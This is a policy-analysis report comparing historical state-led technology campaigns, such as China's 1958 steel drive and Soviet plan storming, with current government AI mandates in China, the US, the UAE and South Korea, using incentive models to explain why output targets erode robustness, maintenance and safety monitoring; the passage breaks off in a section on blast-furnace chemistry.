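# What past state-led technology campaigns predict about the reliability of mass AI deployment

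## What is a state-led technology campaign, and which AI rollouts are campaigns?

A state-led technology campaign is a drive in which a government sets a numerical goal and a deadline for producing or adopting a technology, and holds many lower bodies responsible for meeting it. China ran one for steel in 1958. Later campaigns included East Germany's for industrial robots, the Soviet Union's for factory computers, and China's in this century for solar panels and computing centres. Since 2025 several governments have begun to treat artificial intelligence similarly, ordering ministries, armies, schools or whole industries to adopt it by a certain date. The older campaigns left records of how much equipment arrived, how well it worked, who repaired it and what became of accident reports. These records are some of the best evidence available on how political deadlines affect a technology, though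 people can reasonably disagree about how far they apply to software.

Scholars do not agree on what counts as a campaign. The political scientist Kristen Looney defines state campaigns as "policies that demand high levels of mobilization to achieve dramatic change" (discussed in Teets, Gold and colleagues, 2021, *Kristen E. Looney's Mobilizing for Development*). On her account, officials mobilise in every campaign, but ordinary people join only some. Her cases come from Taiwan and South Korea as well as China, so campaigns are not unique to communist parties. Xueguang Zhou (2022), in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance*, treats campaign-style mobilisation as a normal and common way of governing China, which its rulers have to run through a very long chain of command.

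Chinese leaders continued to use campaign methods after Mao Zedong. Deng Xiaoping told his colleagues in 1978 to rely on the masses without launching campaigns. Elizabeth Perry argues in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns* that later leaders kept the technique but stopped using the word. Her main example is the drive to build a "New Socialist Countryside", which the Communist Party announced in 2005. Jessica Teets doubts that example in her review with colleagues, writing that most researchers class the programme as an ordinary policy initiative, partly because no work teams went to the villages.

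Specialists can disagree over a single programme, so it helps to define a technology campaign by features that anyone can check in a government document. In this report, a campaign has a numerical goal, such as tonnes of steel or a percentage of schools, and a date for meeting it. It has enough political backing from the top that officials who miss the goal expect to lose funding or damage their careers. It also has many implementers, such as factories, local governments, agencies, schools or hospitals, which usually report their own results. The central government can use the goal and date to rank provinces, and backing from the top makes the ranking matter to the people in them. Because results are self-reported, those same people can supply the figures used to rank them. Looney's definition requires neither a number nor a date, so this one is narrower and leaves out some drives that she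 would include.

Calling an effort a campaign does not imply that it worked or failed. Perry cites a 1977 study by Charles Cell, who judged Maoist economic campaigns favorably except for the Great Leap Forward, the drive of 1958 to 1960 that ended in famine. She also cites Michel Oksenberg, who studied the irrigation drive of 1957–58 and thought it set back China's water development on balance, partly because it damaged the reporting system.

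A subsidy alone is not a campaign, though campaigns usually include subsidies. A government that offers a tax credit on electric cars lowers their price, but no local official has to explain a shortfall in sales. After Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities competed to become national hubs by writing their own AI strategies, building research parks and offering companies generous subsidies, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy. The rivalry among officials answering a call from above pushes a case like this towards a campaign more than the money does.

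A state-led technology campaign has to get a technology into thousands of places, most of which nobody from the capital will ever inspect. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, was not a campaign in this sense, although it had a president's backing, enormous funding and acute time pressure. It had to produce one result, and the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that the design worked.

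Adoption driven by companies and users is harder to separate from a campaign, because the two often happen at the same time. A restaurant that takes orders through a phone app because its customers like it can drop the app when it stops being profitable, without having to answer to a superior. But restaurants across China connected to such apps during Internet Plus, a 2015 state plan. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who watched the plan up close, believes it gave the industry a real push. He also concedes that no one can fully separate the effect of such a policy from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes claim credit for what was happening anyway.

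### What "reliability" covers

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". But conditions change, and a campaign tends to record how a machine performs on the day of an official visit, not two winters later. So it is better to split reliability into robustness, maintenance and safety monitoring. An ordinary office lift can illustrate all three.

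A system is robust if it keeps working correctly in conditions its makers didn't test. The lift passed its handover test with two engineers aboard; it is robust if it also stops level with the floor on a hot afternoon with ten people inside. The White House memorandum includes a similar concept, which covers performance "outside intended operating conditions".

Maintenance is the repair, updating, retesting and staffing that keep a system working after installation. For the lift, that means a mechanic who comes every few months and a budget to pay for the visits. AI software has no cables to wear out, but it needs maintenance when its supplier replaces the underlying model or its users start giving it a different kind of work. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum on AI in American civilian agencies from the White House's Office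 of Management and Budget (OMB), uses the term "significant modification" for a change to an AI application, or to the way people use it, that is large enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. After such a change, maintenance includes testing the system again.

Safety monitoring means detecting, reporting and acting on failures and near-failures once a system is in use. For example, if lift doors close on a visitor's arm and spring back without causing harm, the building manager records it, tells the manufacturer and has the sensor checked. The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, which would cover a broken lift but might well not cover a near-injury like this one.

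The rest of this report evaluates campaigns on all three parts. A campaign can do well on one and badly on another, and its numerical target usually measures none of them.

### China's AI Plus plan

AI Plus is the closest in scale to the older campaigns of the AI plans now in force. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), adopted it on 21 August 2025, published it five days later and addressed it to every province and ministry. Its six priority areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (jobs, schooling, health care), governance, and global cooperation.

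The State Council set numerical targets for two kinds of product, "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Their penetration rate must exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 2035 goal, which has no figure, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

A penetration rate is the share of organisations, people or sectors that use a technology, regardless of how deeply they use it. The State Council did not define what it meant by the term. The plan's list of smart devices includes internet-connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. If 80 of a factory's 100 employees carry a phone with a built-in AI assistant, but no machine on the shop floor runs AI, the penetration rate is 80% when counting employees, which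 is above the 2027 goal. It is 100% when counting firms with at least one such device, and zero when counting production lines.

It is also unclear what the percentages are measured against. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with backgrounds in law or policy, whether the 70% and 90% referred to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text is unclear. One of the six areas is global cooperation, and it is hard to say what a 70% rate would mean there. Translations also differ. The English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, while Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* uses "usage rate". The choice of word matters because many people own devices whose AI functions they never use.

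These targets may be too loose to count as numerical goals. Sheehan thinks they are borderline impossible to hit and "more gestural than actual". In his account, though, such plans don't depend on the targets and work as a call and response. The top leadership signals a priority, and officials can expect better performance marks and faster promotion for almost anything they do to advance it. If he is right, the vagueness may even help the campaign, since each implementer can choose a version of the goal it can meet.

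He doubts the response will be as strong this time, because local governments used to respond to such calls by spending money and now have less of it. By the figures he cites, fiscal revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% or so in 2025. But he also notes that the richest cities are in better financial shape and that the plan gives officials everywhere some political cover to experiment. On balance he leans towards the gloomier view, which would make AI Plus formally a campaign, but one with less force behind it than its predecessors had.

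At lower levels of government, the goals become countable. In January 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies posted the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). It sets targets for 2027 of 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses that other firms can copy, and 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". The benchmark firms resemble the model villages and key sites that Perry describes in Maoist campaigns, where officials trained before taking the campaign home. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that seven national authorities issued a plan for transport, also with a goal for 2027.

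The State Council called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and it named hallucinations (confident false output) among the dangers. It set no numerical safety targets or deadlines.

### AI mandates in other countries

Outside China, AI rollouts combine the four features in different ways, and being a campaign is a matter of degree. The rollout in American civilian agencies is the least like a campaign. The United Arab Emirates' rollout is the most like AI Plus, and its percentage target has the same problem.

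The OMB memorandum of 3 April 2025 gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish a compliance plan and, for large departments, an AI strategy, and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. It has presidential backing, since it carries out an executive order. In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed a "widening gap" in adoption largely on bureaucracy and old procurement rules. Agencies also report on their own AI uses, in an inventory they must update at least once a year.

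OMB set no target for the share of staff, tasks or services that should use AI. Its longest deadline, 365 days, applied to safeguards. By April 2026 agencies had to document that they test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using any such system that falls short. However, small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting adoption, may waive a safeguard after a written assessment. Still, because the order's firmest date concerns testing, it is fairer to call it an AI mandate without a target than a campaign.

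The military's version is much closer to a campaign. A memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three AI projects. These would follow seven department-wide projects, which had six months to hold a first demonstration with real users. One of the seven is meant to give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the department's AI office to arrange for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The same office ranks projects by speed and impact, and progress is reported to the deputy secretary every month. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the office was also given 30 days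 to define measures of "deployment velocity".

The military has dates, backing and monthly reports from many units. Its numbers measure speed and the number of projects, but don't set a required level of use. Usage figures will still help decide which tools keep their funding, and exercises without meaningful AI face a budget review. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

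Trump's June 2026 memorandum extended the push to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security apparatus, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days. Some of the deadlines are for speeding up purchasing, and others are for common testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. The White House set no adoption figure here either.

In 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced a mandate to bring AI textbooks, tablet software that adapts exercises to each pupil, into classrooms in March 2025. Mathematics, English and computing came first, in selected grades, with more subjects and grades to follow up to 2028. The goal was in effect to cover every school for the chosen grades and subjects, with a set date and a minister's backing. The rollout fits the pattern of a campaign least well on self-reporting, because a ministry can count textbook subscriptions without relying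 on reports from schools, though those counts don't show whether teachers use the software.

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic AI here means systems that act and make decisions with minimal human intervention. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that federal bodies will be assessed on how quickly they adopt the tools. The prime minister was reviewing progress in person by 12 May, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The goal has a number, a deadline and strong government backing, but sectors, services and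 operations are three different measures. A government could reach 50% of sectors by placing one agent in every other sector, long before agents handled half of its operations.

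## Why do campaigns meet their targets and fall short on quality?

A government could reach a goal like the Emirates' 50% honestly and still change little, because people put their time into whatever the goal counts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked why employers who could easily reward measurable results mostly pay fixed wages instead. Their explanation was that most jobs contain several tasks, and rewarding one draws effort away from the others. A teacher on test-score bonuses, for example, has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking, which standard exams miss. In a technology campaign, the central government is the employer and the implementer is the teacher. Officials in the capital can count installed machines much more easily than they can tell whether the machines work well.

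### The measured task and the unmeasured one

In the simplest version, a worker splits effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$. The employer gains a benefit $B(t_1,t_2)$ from the two together but sees only a noisy signal of the first, $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$. It pays $w = \alpha x + \beta$: a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a bonus at rate $\alpha$ on the signal. The worker bears a private cost $C(t_1+t_2)$, which depends only on total effort and climbs more steeply as effort grows. Noise in the signal also makes the bonus uncertain. A worker with risk aversion $r$ counts that as a further cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. So the worker chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximise

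$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1+t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}r\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

If the worker moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, total effort and its cost stay the same, but expected pay rises by $\alpha$. The same is true of every further hour, so any positive bonus leads the worker to spend no time on the unmeasured task ($t_2 = 0$).

A bigger bonus only adds hours to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that removing the bonus can work better. They assume that a worker is content to work up to some amount $\bar{t}$ for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the time as the employer asks. The employer gets fewer hours but in the right proportions. If the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that $B$ is zero without it, the fixed wage is always better for the employer, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

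That assumption does a lot of work, and many real jobs are less extreme. When the two tasks compete only partly, and the worker does some of the unmeasured one unprompted, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little extra effort on each task, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast effort on each task becomes burdensome, and $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. Suppose the signal has no noise, $C_{22}$ is 1, and extra effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks don't interfere, the best rate is 1, the full value of the extra effort. If $C_{12}$ is 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5. If extra effort on the unmeasured task is also worth 3 instead of 1, the rate is −0.5, and the employer would do best to charge people for doing the measured task.

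$C_{12}$ can also have the opposite sign, meaning that doing one task makes the other easier. The employer should then pay a stronger bonus than it otherwise would. For example, a factory may learn to make good panels by making a great many of them. So whether a numerical target damages quality depends partly on whether the technology makes quality compete with quantity for staff time or makes it partly a by-product of quantity.

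### A thousand offices

Suppose a ministry tells an agency to connect 1,000 offices to an AI system within 12 months. The agency has ten staff, which gives it 120 staff-months. Connecting an office takes 0.1 staff-month, and testing the connection under realistic conditions takes another 0.1. Connecting all 1,000 offices uses 100 staff-months, and the remaining 20 are enough to test 200 of them. The agency reports that it connected every office, but 800 offices are using a system that has not been tested there under realistic conditions.

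Nobody in this example is lazy or dishonest. A director who tested every office along the way would have connected only 600 by the end of the year and would have to explain a 40% shortfall. If the ministry paid a bonus for every connection, with no cap, the result would be even worse, because the staff could connect 1,200 offices and test none.

Suppose the ministry counts only tested offices. Each now takes 0.2 staff-month, so the agency finishes 600. Let a tested office be worth 1 and an untested one $v$. The rush, with 200 tested offices and 800 untested ones, produces $200 + 800v$, while the careful approach produces 600, so the rush is better whenever $v$ is above 0.5. That may well be true for software that drafts routine letters, but $v$ could be negative for software that screens benefit claims, since an untested office may wrongly cut people off. A campaign's defenders and critics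 can therefore disagree only about $v$.

Counting tested offices also shifts the problem to the tests, because nobody measures how thorough they are. If staff cut the time per test from 0.1 staff-month to 0.02, they can connect and "test" all 1,000 offices in exactly 120 staff-months.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose assigning the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. If five staff do the connecting and five do the testing on a flat salary, the agency again finishes 600 offices, and the testers gain nothing by hurrying. The separation has to hold in practice, though. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government had a state body outside the factories inspect their output, and the scheme fell short of its goals.

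In the same paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a bonus for output encourages a worker to run a machine hard and skip the servicing if someone else owns it and the wear is hard to value. The employer's best contract is then a fixed wage. If the worker owns the machine, the worker bears its loss in value, and strong rewards for output become safe. Their example is fast-food chains that owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A school that receives tablets from a ministry is closer to the salaried manager than to the franchisee, but campaigns usually give it strong incentives like the franchisee's.

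That evidence is about how firms write contracts. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) cites research on public officials who satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. One of the cited studies, by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), examined England's health service, where ambulances had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services recorded a suspiciously large number of arrivals just under eight minutes, and inspectors found that staff had altered times.

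Some of the best evidence that targets need not harm quality also comes from England. Carol Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with Scottish ones, which did not face the same waiting-time targets. Waits fell in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or discharged patients in worse health. Perhaps doctors' professional standards protected the unmeasured work, or rising budgets gave hospitals time to do it as well. Damage to quality is therefore avoidable, and a two-task model that assumes no professional pride and a fixed supply of hours probably overstates it.

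### The end of the month

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker earns a little more for each extra unit and works at a steady pace. A campaign target instead sets a threshold on a date. If the target is 1,000 connected offices by 31 December, an agency with 999 has failed.

In *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés to describe how managers behave under such rules. Factories in the 1930s and 1940s had monthly output plans, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on meeting them. Materials often arrived late, so the start of a month could be slack. Near the end, managers ordered overtime, accepted substitute materials, improvised tools, and rushed to get goods out before output was counted. This practice, called *shturmovshchina*, or storming, meant that a product's quality depended partly on when in the month it was made.

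The managers Berliner described also protected themselves by hoarding labour, parts and spare capacity, favouring products that were easy to make over those that customers wanted, and hiring fixers to obtain supplies through personal connections. Each practice made sense for the factory that adopted it, but parts hoarded at one factory were missing at another, which made the second factory's deliveries later and its storming worse.

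Campaigns aimed at workers had similar problems. From 1929 the Communist Party promoted "shock work", in which workers pledged to exceed their quotas. According to Saylor Academy's *1929*, official statistics put 29% of industrial workers in the movement by the end of that year and 65% a year later. This share was in effect a penetration rate, and it rose while the title of shock worker lost its value. Many of the contests took place mainly on paper, or let managers get around legal limits on compulsory overtime. Short bursts of effort were also poorly suited to complex production.

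Poor Soviet quality may have had causes other than targets. Many workers in the 1930s had just left the countryside and would have spoiled a lot of work under any system. Their inexperience can't fully explain the problem, though, since the same managerial habits persisted into the 1980s, when Soviet industry had plenty of skilled workers. Constant shortages also meant that customers took what they could get. Filtzer (2010), in *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system*, mainly blames the hostile relationship between the Soviet elite and its workforce. He describes bursts of forced overtime between long stretches of wasted time, and a general disregard for quality. His explanation is harder to dismiss, because the workers he describes and the managers Berliner describes were under the same plans, and each group's behaviour gave the other a reason to continue.

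### Who pays for the mistake

A private firm that sold spoiled goods every month would lose customers and eventually run out of money. János Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986) explains why a socialist firm often did not run out of money. A firm's budget constraint is soft when some other institution, typically the state, will cover its overspending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely managers think a rescue is, the softer the constraint, the less they respond to prices and the more waste there is.

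A hypothetical city can build a plant for 100 million yuan. The plant has a 30% chance of earning 200 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing, so the city would lose 40 million on average and shouldn't build it if it bears its own losses. But if the city's leaders believe there is a 60% chance that the province will cover the loss, the city's expected gain is $0.3 \times 100 - 0.7 \times 100 \times 0.4$, or 2 million yuan. The plant is still as bad an investment overall, but the city gains on average from building it whenever the chance of rescue is above about 57%.

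Soft budget constraints also explain why failed projects last. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials who supervise a failing state firm prefer to keep it going and gamble on its recovery, because privatising it would mean recognising the loss and their own failure. A mayor who opened a smart-city centre on television has the same reason to keep funding it after it fails.

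Under Kornai's mechanism, AI targets have less force if those who would provide a rescue have run out of money. Sheehan describes local governments in China that delay paying employees and contractors, and some that squeeze businesses for fines and alleged back taxes. These shortages should discourage speculative building, but may not do so in the sectors Beijing has named as priorities, because a city short of cash can still expect help with a flagship project when it can't expect any for a road.

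### Promotion contests

Chinese local officials rarely share directly in a project's profits, so the usual explanation for their ambition is promotion. In a 2005 study, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts if their provinces' economies grew faster. On this view, the Communist Party has its officials compete for promotion.

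Promotion contests differ from ordinary bonuses because only rank matters. If every province doubles its number of AI parks, no governor gains rank, but any governor who had stayed out would have lost it. Officials therefore have reason to overshoot the national target and to pick projects that a superior will notice before the next round of appointments. They also tend to change posts within a few years, leaving repairs to successors who get little credit for them.

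The evidence that Chinese officials win promotion by delivering growth is mixed. A 2012 study of Central Committee members' ranks by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no sign that the party rewarded strong growth. Factional ties, education and the revenue a province collected predicted advancement better. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that performance matters more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. That may explain much of the disagreement, since a general secretary choosing a provincial party chief worries about loyalty, while a city choosing a county head is freer to reward results. The difference between levels also matters for technology campaigns, which depend mostly on counties and cities.

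A study by Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, Xiao Yu Wang and Shuang Zhang casts further doubt on the idea that the promotion contest selects good administrators. Under China's one-child policy, mayors who reported better results on limiting births were more likely to be promoted, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used birth figures reconstructed from later data. The party apparently rewarded reported results rather than actual ones. Officials can therefore compete hard in such a contest without improving the outcome it is meant to measure.

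Promotion may not drive campaigns in every country. American agency heads do not compete for a place on a Central Committee, and South Korean ministers answer to a president and voters. A weaker form of the contest may carry over, in which a central office ranks agencies against one another and publishes or circulates the ranking.

### How bad news gets lost

Gordon Tullock in 1965 and Anthony Downs in 1967 gave the classic accounts of how hierarchies lose information. Each official summarises what subordinates send up and has some reason to leave out what reflects badly on the office. Even if each official leaves out only a little, the total loss can be large. Suppose villages report faults to Beijing through the township, county, prefecture and province. If officials pass on four out of five reports at each of the five handovers, about a third reach Beijing.

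A campaign makes the filtering worse because a supervisor's score is the sum of the subordinates' scores. A county head who exposes a township's false figure lowers the county's total. In a separate study of collusion among local governments, Xueguang Zhou described intermediate officials who help those below them prepare for inspections from above, as one would expect if they all share a stake in the result. Accident reports go through the same officials.

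Party officials and accountants limited how much Berliner's managers could cheat. Another CIA analysis, based on the accounts of hundreds of Soviet refugees, describes roughly how much these watchdogs allowed. A director could count 1% of next month's expected output towards this month's plan without objection, provided that the factory made it up later. A director who kept falling behind could expect one of the watchdogs to denounce him to advance their own career.

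The limits were looser at the level of the whole economy. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) compared official growth claims with output figures for individual products. The official totals gave the impression that governments generally fulfilled their plans, but the product figures showed that they could not have done so. A total for "industry" is less reliable than a count of tonnes of cement delivered because it depends on choices about prices and categories that few outsiders can check. The same is true of the share of an economy using AI.

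### The case for campaigns

Despite these shortfalls in quality, there are serious reasons for governments to keep running campaigns, and the best of them are based on how bureaucracies behave without campaigns.

Zhou argues that bureaucracies run on rules that make officials predictable but also slow. Departments guard their own responsibilities, and a task that falls between two of them may go undone for years. When routine fails, higher authorities use a campaign to suspend it temporarily, make departments work together and focus everyone on one task. In the two-task model, Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works because staff will follow the employer's wishes when they have no incentive to do otherwise. An agency that has always worked on paper may lack that willingness and, without pressure, keep working the old way. Without a campaign, 40 offices might be connected instead of 1,000,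 and 40 careful connections are worth less than 1,000 poorly tested ones under most values of $v$.

The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann defends a different part of the Chinese system. In his account, Beijing often sets a broad aim, lets selected places try their own methods, and then spreads the ones that work. The best-known case is the special economic zones, which began with a few southern cities in 1980 and spread along the coast from 1984. Local failures do limited harm under this arrangement, and the central government learns from them.

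However, policy experiments can mislead when the places that run them are unrepresentative. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied several hundred Chinese policy experiments since 1980 and found that over 80% took place in localities richer than average. Local politicians also put extra effort and resources into their trials, so results looked better than they would elsewhere. And a campaign with a single target and deadline tends to crowd out the experimentation Heilmann admires, because a county that must connect everything by December has little time to try something, find that it fails, and try again.

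Sheehan makes a third defence, which is the most relevant to AI. He describes Chinese plans as a call from the top that officials and investors answer. He concedes that many of the resulting projects are clearly wasteful, but thinks that together they can be worthwhile if the technology is useful in enough places and the potential gains are large. After the 2017 national AI plan, a police bureau in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered firms up to 5 million yuan each in research subsidies. A university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI.

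A campaign could make money overall even if most of its projects fail. Suppose 100 cities each spend 10 million yuan on an AI project, and 95 projects return nothing while five return 300 million yuan each. An inspector who picks a project at random has a 95% chance of finding waste, yet the country spends 1 billion yuan and gets 1.5 billion back. With only three successes, it loses 100 million. This reasoning also assumes that the cities try different things. If all 100 buy the same chatbot because a superior praised it, their projects will tend to succeed or fail together, and competition for promotion encourages that sort of copying.

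Sheehan thinks the government's calls needed both free-spending local governments and private investors who believed that following the government would make them rich. Startups mostly avoided government contracts and paperwork, so the plans worked mainly by encouraging private investment and ambition. By his figures, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from 974 deals worth about $25 billion in 2021 to 510 deals worth $8.6 billion in 2024. He also suspects that China's technology boom of the 2010s was at least as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. If so, campaigns have received some credit that belongs to the growing economy.

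A plan can give officials political cover even when money is short, because that cover costs little. The same officials may still fear reporting bad news, so they may feel free to start a doubtful project but not to report that it failed.

### What would show which cause is at work

A dead terminal in a village office is consistent with every explanation above. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which terminals are dead, who installed them and when.

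| Cause | What should appear in the records | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to the measured task | Whatever the target leaves out gets worse, even in well-funded bodies, and recovers when separate staff have time reserved for testing | Uncounted quality holds up as the numbers rise, as in English hospitals |
| Storming | Installations bunch just before the deadline, and those from the last weeks fail more often | Late installations are as reliable as early ones |
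| Soft budgets | Implementers that expect a rescue build more and leave more of it idle | Places that bear their own losses have just as much idle equipment |
| Promotion contests | Officials with a promotion in reach overshoot their targets more than those close to retirement | Officials' ages and prospects make no difference |
| Filtered bad news | Reported results exceed independent counts, by more where reports pass through more levels | Inspectors' counts match the reports at every level |
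| Signal and response | Private firms and uses survive after the subsidies end | Activity stops when the money does |

The storming test is the easiest to run, since it needs only installation dates and fault logs. The promotion test takes more work because loyal officials may get both the better projects and the better jobs, so a researcher would have to compare officials with similar connections. The signal-and-response test is the hardest because an industry's momentum may predate the plan, as Sheehan conceded in the case of Internet Plus. A fair comparison would track the industries named in a plan and similar ones it left out for several years after the money stopped.

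## What did output targets do to steel and robots?

The records of China's steel drive of 1958 and East Germany's robot programme of the early 1980s are detailed enough to show how reported totals stopped matching the goods produced. Both campaigns began as modest plans that engineers could defend. Political leaders then multiplied the targets, overruled or punished people who warned them, and announced that the country had met the new targets.

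### Doubling steel in a year

In the mid-1950s China needed large amounts of steel for railways, harbours and power lines, but the big steelworks that Soviet advisers recommended depended on that same infrastructure. Donald Wagner's *The Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel, 1958–60* describes how the steel ministry turned instead to small blast furnaces of modern design, typically 50 to 80 cubic metres, which could use local ore and serve local buyers. Engineers who met in June 1957 advised against building large plants where transport was poor. A plant with a 50-cubic-metre furnace cost about 18,000 yuan, or 30 years' pay for an industrial worker. Wagner thinks the strategy suited the conditions of the time.

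In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong said that China would overtake Britain in steel and other major products within 15 years. *The Great Famine* puts the first steel target for 1958 at 6.2 million tonnes, up from the 5.35 million made in 1957. By August Mao had persuaded the Politburo, the party's top committee, to raise it to 8.5 million, and later that month its members settled on 10.7 million, double the 1957 figure. *Round the Week* (Peking Review, 1959) reports that every newspaper published the decision on 1 September, when four months of the year remained. At their 1957 pace, steelworks would have made about 3.6 million tonnes by then and would have had to quadruple their monthly output to meet the target.

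Regional officials had already been competing to promise higher output. In June the metallurgy ministry drew on regional meetings to forecast more than 30 million tonnes for 1959 and 80 or 90 million for 1962, and Mao approved the forecast for circulation. After that, excessive targets and boasting became rampant, according to the party's own chronology, *History of the Chinese Communist Party* (Foreign Languages Press, 1991). Officials lost nothing in June by promising too much, but they risked a political label if they were cautious. The year before, the party had branded half a million or more people "rightists", according to an essay from the Association for Asian Studies. According to Wagner, the party also demoted or dismissed engineers and economists who had warned of predictable consequences.

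### Four kinds of furnace

Wagner (2011), in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, complains that historians have lumped together four technologies with very different results. Most popular accounts of what followed are about peasants melting cooking pots in their backyards, which he thinks is mostly the wrong story.

| Furnace | Where and when | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
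| Small modern blast furnaces | A ministry design; in April 1958 the government called for 13,000 small steelworks | Useful where builders finished them, but how many they finished is uncertain |
| Large traditional furnaces | Sichuan, Hunan and other regions with the skills | Supplied local users and sent iron to the big steelworks |
| Very small traditional furnaces | Poor, isolated districts such as the Dabieshan mountains | Supplied local users, but burned charcoal and so threatened forests |
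| "Furnaces of the masses" | Across the countryside, after Mao's appeal of 29 September 1958 | A massive failure, over within a couple of months |

Mao made his appeal after visiting a small traditional ironworks in Anhui province, where the furnace looked like something anyone could build. *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (MacroPolo, 2018) estimates that the steel drive occupied about 100 million people, in an industry that had employed fewer than four million. But by 2 December, Peking Review was already describing the use of native-style furnaces as a period of "popularization" that would now give way to larger, integrated works. Wagner reads this as a face-saving retreat.

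In August 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai reported that China had made 13.69 million tonnes of pig iron (the raw product of a blast furnace) in 1958. Modern plants made 9.5 million tonnes of it, and small furnaces made about 4 million. His total excluded another 4 to 5 million tonnes that was fit only for simple farm tools.

According to Wagner, the trouble started months before the backyard phase, when a reasonable design had to meet an unreasonable output target. The government claimed 50,000 small steelworks by the end of July, 240,000 in August and 350,000 by mid-September. Nobody knows how many of them produced anything significant. Wagner found one furnace in Sichuan, apparently from this period, whose inner walls suggest that no one ever used it. Henan province reported 2 million tonnes of pig iron for 1958, up from 3,600 tonnes the year before. In a survey of 104 small ironworks at the end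 of 1958, a tonne of pig iron cost 108 yuan at one works and 852 at another.

Some places did well. In Fenghuangwo, a commune in the Dabieshan mountains, peasants built several hundred furnaces of a type they already knew and made 700 tonnes of pig iron and 100 tonnes of steel. In November 1958 the commune opened a small steelworks with more modern equipment to process the iron. The story comes from a propaganda magazine, but Wagner is inclined to believe it because the technical details are clear and the district had a long tradition of making iron.

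### Why the metal was poor

A blast furnace burns charcoal, coal or coke to make carbon monoxide, which strips the oxygen from iron ore:

$$\mathrm{Fe_2O_3 + 3\,CO \rightarrow 2\,Fe + 3\,CO_2}$$

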